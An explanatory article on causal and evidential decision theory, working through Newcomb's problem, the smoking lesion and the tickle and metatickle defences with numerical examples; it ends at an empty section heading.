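# Conditioning on one's own inclination and the tickle defence in decision theory

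## What do the causal and evidential theories say, and why might an inclination matter?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between options when it does not know how they will turn out. The usual method is to give each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), take the probability-weighted average for each option, and rank the options by these averages. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which probabilities to use. This disagreement matters most when an agent's own behaviour is a symptom of something the agent cannot observe.

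Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe such a case, which they call the toxoplasmosis problem. In an imagined world, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes them some discomfort. Someone hands a person a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and cannot transmit the parasite, but carriers of the parasite pet kittens more often than other people do. We can add that the person notices a strong urge to pet the kitten before deciding whether to do so.

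The urge ought to raise the person's estimate that they are infected. It is less obvious whether the urge should change what they do, or whether actually petting the kitten would be further bad news. To keep these questions apart, it helps to distinguish an agent's *inclination*, the option it is about to take before it reflects on that disposition, from its *final choice*, the option it takes after any such reflection. The two are usually the same but can differ.

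### Two ways of averaging

Write a for an option, s for a state of the world, P for the agent's probabilities and u(s, a) for the utility of taking a when s holds. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed, ranks options by

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · u(s, a)

where P(s | a) is the probability of s on the supposition that the agent takes a. V(a) measures how welcome it would be to learn that one was going to take a. Evidential decision theory is therefore the view that one should choose the option whose being chosen would be the best news.

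Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the option expected to cause the best results. In the version that David Lewis published in 1981, the formula is

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · u(K, a)

Each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as a maximally detailed claim about which of the agent's concerns its present acts can causally affect, which they cannot, and in what way. According to Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, if there is always a fact about what each option would lead to, a dependency hypothesis is a list of what would happen if the agent took each option. (Lewis thought that often only the chances were settled, so his lists give the chances of outcomes.) The agent does not know which list is true, and nothing it does now can make a different list true. The causal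 formula therefore weights each K by P(K) rather than P(K | a).

The causal formula needs states that the agent's act does not affect, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat "I will pass" as a fixed background fact when studying makes it more likely. "I would pass if I studied and fail if I did not" is a proper dependency hypothesis, since studying does not affect whether it is true. With states of that kind, both the causal and the evidential formulas can recommend studying, because studying causes passing and, as is usual with causes, is also evidence of its effect.

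### Newcomb's problem

The causal and evidential theories recommend different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing.

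| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works the case with a 90% reliable predictor. The probability of the million is then 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. Treating dollars as utility, the evidential values are

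V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

so evidential decision theory recommends one box, by a wide margin.

In the causal calculation, each column of the table is a dependency hypothesis. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there. Then U(one box) = 1,000,000q and U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000. Both expressions use the same q because the predictor has already acted. Taking both boxes yields 1,000 more in each column, so the agent does not need to estimate q.

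The theories disagree even when the predictor is much less reliable than this. If the predictor has reliability r for both options, V(one box) is 1,000,000r and V(both boxes) is 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so the evidential theory favours one box whenever r exceeds 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that, with high enough stakes, even a mediocre predictor creates a Newcomb-like problem. They mention employers guessing whether employees are trustworthy and parents guessing what their children intend.

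Supporters of one-boxing point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an analogy in reply. Suppose there are two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde", and pressing the one that matches your hair pays a thousand if your hair is dark and a million if it is blonde. Nearly all the people who press "blonde" get rich, but a dark-haired person would gain nothing by pressing it. The chapter also describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, so you can follow her advice without hearing it.

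In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis traces the disagreement to how each side sees the situation. One-boxers think they are choosing between a million and a thousand, while two-boxers think the million is either already there or not, and that they have no choice about it. Lewis was a two-boxer, and elsewhere he criticised the evidential theory for endorsing "an irrational policy of managing the news". Philosophers remain divided. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

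### Fisher's conjecture and the smoking lesion

Newcomb's predictor is imaginary, so decision theorists also use medical cases, in which a hidden bodily condition takes the predictor's place. The most famous comes from a real dispute about smoking. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, the statistician R. A. Fisher (1957) protested that doctors were too sure that cigarettes caused lung cancer. He offered two other explanations for the association. The early stages of cancer might make people want to smoke, or smoking and cancer might have a common cause, "the individual genotype".

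A year later, Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, reported on the smoking habits of German twins. One-egg twins, who share their genes, resembled each other more closely than two-egg twins, and he concluded that genotype has a considerable influence on whether and what people smoke. This supports only half of the conjecture, because Fisher expected but had not shown that the same genes also produce lung cancer. He was wrong about the main question, since smoking does cause lung cancer, and Everitt and colleagues prefer an example about kittens for that reason.

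Philosophers kept the false conjecture because its structure was useful. The doctoral dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) listed "Fisher's smoking gene problem" next to Newcomb's problem as a well-known difficulty for theories like Jeffrey's. It is now usually called the smoking lesion. In Egan's version, from *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Susan is debating whether to smoke. She knows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer, but only because some condition (the "lesion") tends to cause both. Smoking itself does not harm her lungs, and we may suppose that she would enjoy it.

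According to the causal formula, Susan should smoke, because smoking adds pleasure and does no harm whether or not she has the lesion. According to the evidential formula, smoking would be evidence of the lesion and therefore of cancer. If she minds cancer much more than she likes cigarettes, she should abstain. This looks odd, because abstaining does not change her chance of having the lesion and only deprives her of a sign of it. Tobacco companies promoted the common-cause story in the hope that people who believed it would go on smoking. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that, by the evidential theory, believers would have had as much reason to quit as anybody else.

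### Hidden confounders and screening off

The lesion, the parasite and whatever trait the predictor detects are all *hidden confounders*: unobserved factors that influence both what an agent is drawn to and how its options turn out. Everitt and colleagues draw the situation as a graph with arrows running from a hidden state s to the act a and to the outcome e, and another arrow from a to e. The joint probability then splits into three factors:

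P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The evidential theory evaluates an act using P(s | a), and the causal theory uses P(s). By Bayes' rule, P(s | a) = P(s) · P(a | s) / P(a), so the two probabilities differ exactly when some hidden states make the act more likely than others do. In Susan's case, they differ because people with the lesion smoke more.

One further idea, *screening off*, decides whether an urge can close this gap. A screens off B from C when, once A is known, B says nothing more about C:

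P(C | A, B) = P(C | A)

Egan's story has one instance built in. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer, because among people with the lesion smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and likewise among people without it. That is no help to Susan, who cannot see whether she has the lesion. She can, however, notice whether she craves a cigarette. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by making them crave cigarettes. Then the craving screens off the act from the lesion:

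P(lesion | craving, smoke) = P(lesion | craving)

Once Susan has felt the craving, she learns nothing more about her lungs by lighting up. The tickle defence, a reply on behalf of the evidential theory, relies on an equation of this form, in which the act leaves the probability unchanged once the inclination is known. Huttegger illustrates the defence with a deliberately artificial signal, a tickle in the left little finger that occurs only when the million is in the box.

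Inclinations also matter to the causal theory, though for a different reason. The P(K) in its formula is the agent's current probability, so an agent who notices a craving should replace it with P(K | craving). This doesn't change what Susan should do, because smoking is the better option under every dependency hypothesis. But suppose that in the kitten story cat fur made infected people seriously ill and left everyone else unharmed. The best option would then depend on whether the agent is infected, and a strong urge to pet the kitten could be a good causal reason not to. According to Joyce (2009), causal theorists ignore information about their own acts except where it indicates what those acts are likely to cause. Here the urge indicates that petting the kitten is more likely to make the agent ill.

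### Choosing, assigning, and what would have happened

Statisticians who study causal inference have a notation that separates these cases. Let Y be the outcome and X the option a person takes of their own accord. For someone who acts without reflecting, X is also their inclination. Three averages will matter.

E[Y | X=a] is the average outcome among people who chose a. One gets it by watching.

E[Y | do(a)] is the average outcome when somebody assigns a to people regardless of what they would have chosen, as in a randomised trial. In the graph above, the "do" removes the factor P(a | s), because the hidden state no longer affects which option a person gets, and leaves P(s) unchanged.

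Y_a is the outcome a person would get from option a, whether or not they choose it. A person's Y_a values across all options are close to Gallow's list of what each option would lead to. E[Y_a | X=x] is the average of Y_a among people who chose x. When a and x differ, this is an average of outcomes that did not happen, and neither observing people nor running an ordinary randomised trial measures it directly.

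All three have definite values in Newcomb's problem. Suppose half of all players take one box of their own accord and half take both, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group. Half of the opaque boxes then hold the million. For the "do" row, suppose a coin toss assigns each player an option after the predictor has filled the boxes, so the contents still match what 90% of the players would have chosen for themselves.

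| Average winnings | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Those who chose the option, E[Y \| X=a] | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| Those assigned the option, E[Y \| do(a)] | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| What it would bring natural one-boxers, E[Y_a \| X=one box] | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| What it would bring natural two-boxers, E[Y_a \| X=both boxes] | 100,000 | 101,000 |

A natural one-boxer who switches to two boxes still has a 0.9 chance of a full opaque box, so switching is worth 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000. Averaging the two bottom rows, with each group weighted equally, gives the row for assigned options.

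The top row contains the evidential values from before. The "do" row is the causal expected utility for somebody who doesn't know their own inclination. An agent that knows its inclination can instead use the bottom row that matches it, and choosing the option that does best in that row is called the regret decision criterion. In Newcomb's problem, this criterion favours taking both boxes whatever the agent's inclination, as the "do" row does. When the better option depends on the hidden state, the criterion and the "do" row can lead to different choices.

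An agent that works this way treats a fact about itself as evidence, which sounds like evidential reasoning, but then holds the hidden state fixed while it compares its options, which sounds causal. Whether its reasoning is causal, evidential or of some third kind depends largely on whether its final choice is still evidence about the hidden state after it has taken its own urge into account.

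## How does the tickle defence work?

Critics object that, under evidential decision theory, Susan should give up a harmless pleasure. This objection assumes that when she decides, smoking would still give her new evidence about her lungs. Defenders of the theory answer that her craving has already given her that evidence, so the evidential formula favours smoking because she would enjoy it.

### The smoking lesion with a felt urge

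Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. It gives 90% of its carriers an urge to smoke, and 20% of other people have the same urge for unrelated reasons. Of the people with the urge, 80% smoke, against 10% of the people without it, and the lesion makes no further difference to who smokes. Cancer strikes 80% of carriers and 5% of everyone else, smokers or not. Smoking is worth +10 to Susan and cancer −100. In a group of 1,000 people who match these figures exactly, the numbers are:

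| | People | Smokers | Abstainers | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and urge | 180 | 144 | 36 | 0.8 |
| Lesion, no urge | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.8 |
| Urge, no lesion | 160 | 128 | 32 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 640 | 64 | 576 | 0.05 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 338 | 662 | 0.2 |

Suppose first that Susan knows all this but pays no attention to whether she has an urge. Of the 338 smokers, 146 have the lesion, and of the 662 abstainers, 54 do. So

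P(lesion | smoke) = 146 / 338 = 0.4320

P(lesion | abstain) = 54 / 662 = 0.0816

The risk of cancer is 0.8 with the lesion and 0.05 without it, which gives

P(cancer | smoke) = 0.4320 × 0.8 + 0.5680 × 0.05 = 0.374

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.0816 × 0.8 + 0.9184 × 0.05 = 0.111

and the evidential values are

V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × 0.374 = −27.4

V(abstain) = 0 − 100 × 0.111 = −11.1

Abstaining wins by about 16 points. This is the verdict that critics of the evidential theory find absurd.

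Suppose Susan now notices that she has the urge to smoke. Only the 340 people who share this urge are relevant to her. Of these, 272 smoke, and 144 of the smokers have the lesion. The other 68 don't smoke, and 36 of them have the lesion.

P(lesion | urge, smoke) = 144 / 272 = 0.529

P(lesion | urge, abstain) = 36 / 68 = 0.529

The two probabilities are equal, so the urge screens off the act from the lesion. The risk of cancer is therefore the same whichever she does, namely 0.529 × 0.8 + 0.471 × 0.05 = 0.447, and

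V(smoke | urge) = 10 − 44.7 = −34.7

V(abstain | urge) = 0 − 44.7 = −44.7

Smoking now wins by exactly 10, which is what a cigarette is worth to her.

Both scores are worse than before because the urge raises the probability of the lesion from 0.2 to 0.529, and nothing Susan does afterwards will lower it. The score for smoking falls by only about 7 points, while the score for abstaining falls by almost 34. Four in five smokers have the urge, so Susan's score for smoking before she looked inward already reflected most of this added risk. Only one in ten abstainers has the urge, so the old score for abstaining, −11.1, mostly reflected people who never wanted a cigarette, and abstaining won't make Susan one of them.

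Someone who finds no urge on introspection reaches the same ranking. Among the 660 people without the urge, the probability of the lesion is 20 / 660, about 0.03, and the risk of cancer is about 0.073. Smoking scores +2.7 and abstaining −7.3. Smoking therefore scores 10 higher than abstaining both among people with the urge and among people without it, but 16 lower when the two groups are pooled. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because the proportion of people with the urge differs so much between smokers and abstainers.

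The causal formula favours smoking by 10 both before and after Susan notices the urge. Before she notices it, the formula uses the unconditional risk of 0.2 and assigns 10 − 20 = −10 to smoking and −20 to abstaining. Afterwards, it assigns −34.7 to smoking and −44.7 to abstaining, the same values as the evidential formula.

The urge in this example is a rather poor guide to the lesion. Nearly half of the people who feel it are healthy, so Susan remains unsure whether she has the lesion. The defence requires that the lesion influence the act only through the urge, and that the agent be able to tell whether she has the urge. It does not require a signal as good as the tickle in the little finger that Huttegger uses.

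### From the tickle to the metatickle

Some hidden causes produce no sensation. A lesion could make smoking seem like a good idea without producing a recognisable craving, and Newcomb's predictor might rely on a feature that the player cannot feel. Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a tickle that every thoughtful agent would have, namely knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. This is called a *metatickle*. His argument has three main premises.

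1. If a hidden common cause leads a rational agent to perform an act, it does so only by giving the agent beliefs and desires in the light of which that act comes out best.
2. The agent believes that the common cause works in this way.
3. The agent knows what its beliefs and desires are.

The premise about how common causes work comes from decision theory. Both the causal and the evidential theory derive a rational choice from the agent's probabilities and utilities, so a lesion that makes a rational person smoke must have altered one or the other, for example by making her like the taste. But the lesion might instead damage her reasoning, so that she weighs the same beliefs and desires by a different rule. According to Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Eells dealt with this possibility by assuming that the agent believes the common cause has too little influence on her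 rationality to matter. She believes this because she takes the influence of her training, genetic make-up and whatever else made her rational to be overwhelming by comparison.

The agent must believe all this because the probabilities in the evidential formula are the agent's own. If the lesion worked only through Susan's desires but she thought it moved her hand directly, she would still regard smoking as bad news. Finally, the premise of self-knowledge takes the place of noticing the craving. Susan knows that she values a cigarette at +10 and knows how much she dreads cancer, and the lesion would have had to act through these attitudes.

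Khan sets out the derivation for a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Write C for the presence of the common cause, A for the act, S for the state the agent cares about (here, getting cancer) and T for the metatickle, a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. By the premises about how the cause works and what the agent believes, once T is fixed the cause makes no further difference to the act:

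P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not-C)

The agent knows T, so for the agent P(T) = 1, and T drops out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not-C)

Probabilistic independence runs both ways. If the cause makes no difference to the probability of the act, the act makes no difference to the probability of the cause:

P(C | A) = P(C | not-A)

It remains to get from the cause to the state. If the act is no evidence about the gene, it should be no evidence about cancer either, and so

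P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

This last step uses a further assumption, which is easy to miss. The act and the state must be independent of each other once we know whether the cause is present, as they are for Susan, since carriers who smoke get cancer no more often than carriers who don't. Philosophers of science describe a cause of this sort as forming a *conjunctive fork* with its two effects. Given the fork, we can write

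P(S | A) = P(S | C) · P(C | A) + P(S | not-C) · P(not-C | A)

and the right-hand side keeps the same value if we put not-A for A, because P(C | A) and P(C | not-A) are equal. Eells relied on the fork in 1982. Four years later Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, gave a defence that does without it. The evidential theory, they argued, has to assume something about how rational people deliberate, but nothing in particular about what causation is like.

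There is also a gap between choosing and doing. Beliefs and desires settle what a rational agent chooses, but a person who has chosen not to smoke may light up out of habit, and one who has chosen to smoke may find the packet empty. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, lists a condition on such slips among the key ideas of the defence, alongside the claims about reasons and self-knowledge, and his own version of it shows what it has to achieve. Let D be the choice to do A. Armendt's condition, which he calls symmetric fallibility, is that in each state the slips into A are exactly as probable as the slips out of it:

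P(A, not-D, S | T) = P(not-A, D, S | T)

and the same with not-S in place of S. The total probability of A together with S is then

P(A, S | T) = P(A, D, S | T) + P(A, not-D, S | T) = P(A, D, S | T) + P(not-A, D, S | T) = P(D, S | T)

The act now has the same joint probability with each state as the choice does, so if the choice is no evidence about the state, neither is the act.

Eells and Sober use a somewhat different condition, that the agent should believe the direction of any slip is random with respect to the outcome. They argue that an agent who thought its act would end up matching the hidden state, however its deliberation went, would have no reason to consult a theory of rational choice. Armendt thinks this is true only in extreme cases, and that deliberation can still be well worth doing when slips are correlated with the state.

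### Taking both boxes

Newcomb's problem does not specify a common cause such as a gene, so Eells has to find one. He can reasonably suppose that one exists, because a predictor who is right nine times in ten must be detecting something about the player that also leads to the player's choice. Otherwise the forecasts would be no better than guesses. The common cause is then some earlier state of the player that influences both the forecast and the choice.

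From here the argument is the one about smoking. The earlier state can influence a rational player's choice only by way of beliefs and desires. The player believes this and knows its own mind. So, given what the player knows about itself, taking one box is no evidence that the million is there. Write m for the probability of the million given the metatickle. It is the same for both options, and

V(one box | T) = 1,000,000m

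V(both boxes | T) = 1,000,000m + 1,000

The evidential theorist takes both boxes and expects to be $1,000 better off than if they took only one. The value of m affects how much the player can expect to win, but not which choice is better. A player whose beliefs and desires lead to two-boxing should expect the predictor to have predicted this, so m will be low and the player will probably leave with $1,000.

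Eells was content with that result. In the introduction to *Rational Decision and Causality*, which gives the argument at length, he says that the correct act is to take both boxes, but he disagrees with the philosophers who conclude from this that the evidential rule must go. He calls the rule the principle of maximising conditional expected utility, and he thought that if it could be made to work it would have important advantages over the causal approach. According to Khan, one attraction of the evidential formula is that it gives the same answer however one divides up the possible states. Users of the causal formula must first find states of the right kind, or they make the same mistake as the student who saw no point in studying.

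The argument also suits the Bayesian view of rationality that Eells defends. On this view, decision theory concerns how a person's acts, beliefs and values should fit together, and an act is rational only relative to information the person has. Someone who holds this view will naturally look to the person's own beliefs and desires for the missing information about the lesion or the predictor.

Huttegger complains that the basic version of Eells's argument doesn't make clear whether the metatickle describes the attitudes an agent starts with or the ones it arrives at. When Susan begins to think about smoking, for example, she may hold the beliefs that produced the values −27.4 and −11.1, which favour abstaining. If she then takes stock of her beliefs and desires, her estimates change to favour smoking.

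In *The Logic of Decision Defended* (1981), Richard Jeffrey wrote that his choice rests on "my final credence and desirability functions", meaning the probabilities and utilities he has when deliberation ends. When deliberation begins, an agent's options may be evidence about the world. By the end, on Jeffrey's account, the agent knows what it has decided, and acting on the decision provides almost no further evidence. His example was a prisoner deciding whether to inform on a partner who thinks much as he does. The prisoner's decision is strong evidence of what the partner will do, but he has that evidence as soon as he knows his decision, and he learns hardly anything more by carrying it out.

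Jeffrey's version of the defence does not assume a common cause, and Huttegger thinks that Eells's version didn't need to either. The idea is that once an agent knows its own decision, the act gives it no further information about the hidden state. This idea does not depend on how the state and the decision came to be linked. Jeffrey's version also led him to propose that an agent should choose for the person it expects to be once it has chosen, which is the idea behind ratifiability.

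### How the defence got its name

The argument and its names date from the early 1980s, when causal decision theory was new and supporters of Jeffrey's theory were looking for a reply. Eells wrote his doctoral dissertation on Newcomb's paradox at Berkeley in 1980. He published the argument in a 1981 article, *Causality, Utility, and Decision*, in the same volume of *Synthese* as Jeffrey's paper. The book followed in 1982.

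Lewis criticised "the Tickle Defence" in his 1981 paper on causal decision theory. He conceded that the defence shows a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, but objected that decision theory should also serve people who don't know their own minds so well. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also criticised the defence in a 1983 article, *Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong*. An anthology reprinted the article two years later with a reply by Eells and a postscript on the version that relies on self-knowledge. In the references to a conference paper from the same period, Eells describes that version as "what I have called the 'metatickle defense'". Brian Skyrms, who had his own doubts about the metatickle defence, classed Jeffrey's argument as a hypothetical version of it.

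Eells revised his defence again in a 1984 article, *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation*, which treats self-knowledge as something an agent acquires while deliberating. Sobel (1986) summarises the procedure in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. The agent calculates the evidential value of each option and begins to lean towards one. It then takes this leaning into account, recalculates, and continues until its values, beliefs and leanings stop changing. Eells held that acts would by then no longer be evidence about states they do not cause, although Skyrms had built a model of deliberation in which the process can stall before that point.

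In the 1982 argument, a rational agent already has full knowledge of its beliefs and desires, whereas in the 1984 revision it can begin deliberating without that knowledge. But the conclusion now depends on how deliberation proceeds, which is harder to settle than whether Susan can feel a craving.

### A modest claim and a maximal one

People may use the tickle defence to make claims of very different strength. The modest claim is about certain medical cases. If a hidden condition influences what people do through something they can notice, then anyone who has noticed it can follow the evidential formula without giving up harmless pleasures. This covers Susan, assuming the lesion works through craving, and the person with the kitten, if the parasite works through a felt fondness for cats. Because the claim is about particular diseases, a doctor could in principle find out whether it is true,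 and it requires no theory of what rational agents are like.

The modest claim also leaves the dispute about Newcomb's problem unresolved. An evidential theorist can agree that Susan should smoke and still take one box, arguing that no player has a tickle that captures everything the predictor knows. The theorist then has a good answer to the smoking case, the most embarrassing objection to the theory, and can keep one-boxing, its most distinctive verdict.

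Eells aimed to show much more than this. In *Rational Decision and Causality* he argues that the evidential rule gives the correct answers in the alleged counterexamples "and in general", and that causal decision theory gives the same answers. Armendt, an opponent, says that on this view causal decision theory is superfluous, because the evidential theory is right wherever a theory of rational choice applies. Eells's claim requires that every hidden cause of a rational agent's choice work through beliefs and desires, not merely that some causes produce cravings. The agent must also believe that its choices are caused this way and know its own beliefs and desires, and its slips must not correlate with the state of the world in problematic ways.

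The maximal claim also needs the screening off to be far more exact than it has to be in Susan's case. Suppose that after Susan has noticed her urge, smoking would still raise the probability of the lesion by d compared with abstaining. The lesion adds 0.75 to the risk of cancer, so smoking's advantage over abstaining shrinks from 10 to 10 − 75d, and smoking remains the better option as long as d is less than about 0.13. In Newcomb's problem, let d be the amount by which taking one box would still raise the probability of the million. The advantage of taking two boxes is then 1,000 − 1,000,000d, which is positive only if d is below 0.001. Before the player takes its own beliefs and desires into account, d is 0.8. Even if introspection removed 99% of that connection, d would be 0.008 and the player would still take one box, so Eells's player needs almost perfect self-knowledge to take both.

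Even perfect screening off establishes less than it may seem to. When the act is no longer evidence about the state, the evidential value of an option becomes

V(a | T) = Σ_s P(s | T) · u(s, a)

If the states are of the kind the causal formula requires, this is the causal formula with the probabilities of an agent who knows T. The evidential agent therefore agrees with a causal agent who has the same beliefs about the state. When one option is better in every state, as two-boxing is, the two agree even if their beliefs about the state differ. When the best option depends on the state, they also need to have the same probabilities to be sure of agreeing, and screening off does not guarantee that they do.

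Sobel grants, for the sake of argument, that acts and states are independent by the end of deliberation. His main criticism is that deliberation may by then have given the evidential agent the wrong beliefs about the state. He suspects that defenders overlooked this because they concentrated on problems like Newcomb's own, in which one option is better whatever the state. In a later paper, *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) grants it is plausible that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would never face a conflict between the two theories, but then argues that they would in some problems without a dominant option.

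## When does knowing one's inclination fail to help?

Critics have also attacked Eells's premises that a rational agent knows its own beliefs and desires, and that hidden causes influence its choices only through those beliefs and desires. If a premise fails, the damage to the defence depends on *residual dependence*, which is how much the final choice still reveals about the hidden state once the agent knows its inclination. In Susan's case, the defence still works if the probability of the lesion differs by no more than about 0.13 between her options.

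### Agents who do not know their own minds

Lewis wanted decision theory to apply to people without full self-knowledge too. He thought we could still ask what a partly rational person ought to do, and whether the person's way of deciding leads to the right choice. Eells partly agreed. Sobel quotes him as granting in 1985 that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents".

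Susan's case shows how little ignorance it takes. So far she could tell for certain whether she had an urge to smoke. Suppose instead that her introspection is right nine times in ten, whether or not the urge is there. Of the original 1,000 people, about 372 would then believe that they had the urge. The probability of the lesion is 0.516 among the smokers in this group and 0.284 among the abstainers, so the evidential scores are

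V(smoke) = 10 − 43.7 = −33.7

V(abstain) = 0 − 26.3 = −26.3

and Susan abstains again. Her impression of an urge may be mistaken, and lighting up is further evidence that the urge was real. With these figures her introspection has to be right about 96% of the time before smoking wins. The threshold depends on the stakes, and if a cigarette were worth 20 to her instead of 10, 90% would be enough.

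Eells replied that examples of this kind are contrived, since people rarely have to choose without knowing what they want. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a rival to both standard theories, on which an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would bring the best results. They agree with Eells about the smoking lesion, and add that if everyone in Susan's world followed the evidential formula, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. For the statistics to be true, other people must decide by a different method from hers, and she must be unaware of this. They recommend that philosophers give up the example.

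Abram Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, tried to repair the Smoking Lesion problem by describing agents built not to know their own tastes. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and all robots value being destroyed at −100. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another part uses those beliefs and the robot's utilities to score the options. The first part cannot access the utilities or observe the scoring, so a robot can learn its own tastes only from what it does.

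Demski adds that the evidential robots also act at random a tiny fraction of the time. If only these accidents led to smoking, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, and smoke-lovers would start to smoke. If they smoked freely, smoking would be strong evidence, and they would stop. They end up smoking slightly more often than the accidental rate. A reader derived a formula in the comments that gives 1.5 times that rate when half the robots are smoke-lovers. At this point 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, against about 50% of abstainers, and the extra 0.1 risk of destruction exactly cancels the +10 from smoking. Smoke-lovers therefore almost never smoke, and the hunter destroys them anyway, whereas causal robots in the same position would smoke.

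Another commenter found a flaw in the robots' calculation. A smoke-lover that follows evidential decision theory considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but evaluates that possibility using a smoke-lover's tastes. Someone who did not know their own tastes would evaluate each possibility using the tastes they would have if it were true. The commenter argues that no conflict would then arise.

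The same commenter described a case in which causal robots do worse because of this kind of ignorance. Smoking is now worth +10 to a smoke-lover that is about to be destroyed, but −90 to one that survives, because it later falls ill. Not smoking is worth 0, and the other robots never want to smoke. A causal smoke-lover that thinks it has a 50% chance of being either type calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers ever choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and therefore doomed. It smokes and gets the +10. A third reader replied that the causal robot is right to be cautious given what it believes, and that a little introspection would solve its problem.

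Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, but he considers them a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values. His example supports Lewis, since a smoke-lover that cannot introspect gives up a harmless pleasure by following the evidential formula. The commenter's case weakens the example as an argument for the causal theory, because an agent that keeps its beliefs separate from its tastes can do badly under either theory.

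### A lesion that gets past the urge

Now suppose Susan knows for certain that she has the urge, but the lesion also influences smoking by a route other than the urge. Among people with the urge, carriers smoke with probability 0.9 and non-carriers with probability 0.6. The other figures stay the same.

| People with the urge | Total | Smokers | Abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 180 | 162 | 18 |
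| No lesion | 160 | 96 | 64 |
| Both groups | 340 | 258 | 82 |

The urge no longer screens off the act from the lesion:

P(lesion | urge, smoke) = 162 / 258 = 0.63

P(lesion | urge, abstain) = 18 / 82 = 0.22

The risk of cancer is 0.521 if she smokes and 0.215 if she abstains, and so

V(smoke | urge) = 10 − 52.1 = −42.1

V(abstain | urge) = 0 − 21.5 = −21.5

Abstaining wins by more than 20 points, compared with 24 if she ignored her urge, so noticing the urge has barely helped. Under the causal formula, smoking still wins by 10 points, because the formula uses the same risk of cancer, 0.447, for both options.

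A defender of the evidential theory will ask how the lesion makes carriers smoke more than other people with the same urge. Perhaps the urge isn't the same. Suppose that cravings are either strong or weak, and that people smoke with probability 0.95 if their craving is strong and 0.45 if it is weak. Suppose also that 90% of carriers with an urge have a strong craving, against 30% of non-carriers with an urge. These figures give the same probabilities of smoking as above, 0.9 for carriers with an urge and 0.6 for non-carriers with one. But if Susan notices that her craving is strong, the probability that she has the lesion is 162 / 210 = 0.77 whether she smokes or not, and smoking is again better by 10. "I have an urge" was too coarse a description of her state of mind. Eells's metatickle should avoid this problem because it describes all of the agent's beliefs and desires.

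This reply assumes that the further influence leaves some trace in Susan's mind. She may not be sure that it does, and the evidential formula uses her beliefs. Suppose she gives probability w to the hypothesis that the lesion has an untraceable effect of the size shown in the table, and 1 − w to the hypothesis that it works only through the urge. Then smoking has the higher evidential expected utility as long as w is below about 0.3. She therefore has to find Eells's account of how the lesion works a good deal more likely than the alternative, though she doesn't have to be certain of it.

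If the lesion acts after Susan has decided, for example by making carriers break their resolutions, a defender can apply the formula to decisions instead of acts. Finding herself with a lit cigarette would be evidence that she has the lesion, but deciding to smoke would not be, if carriers and non-carriers with her beliefs and desires make the same decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which extremely rare slips cause trouble. An agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a minute chance of making her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes $1, then taking $100 is a sign of a cosmic ray. It scores 100 − 1,000 = −900, so she takes $1 and confirms her belief. If she had started out expecting to take $100, the same reasoning would have led her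 to take $100. Scoring decisions instead of acts solves the problem when the ray strikes between the decision and the act, but not when it changes the decision itself.

### A cause that changes how the agent reasons

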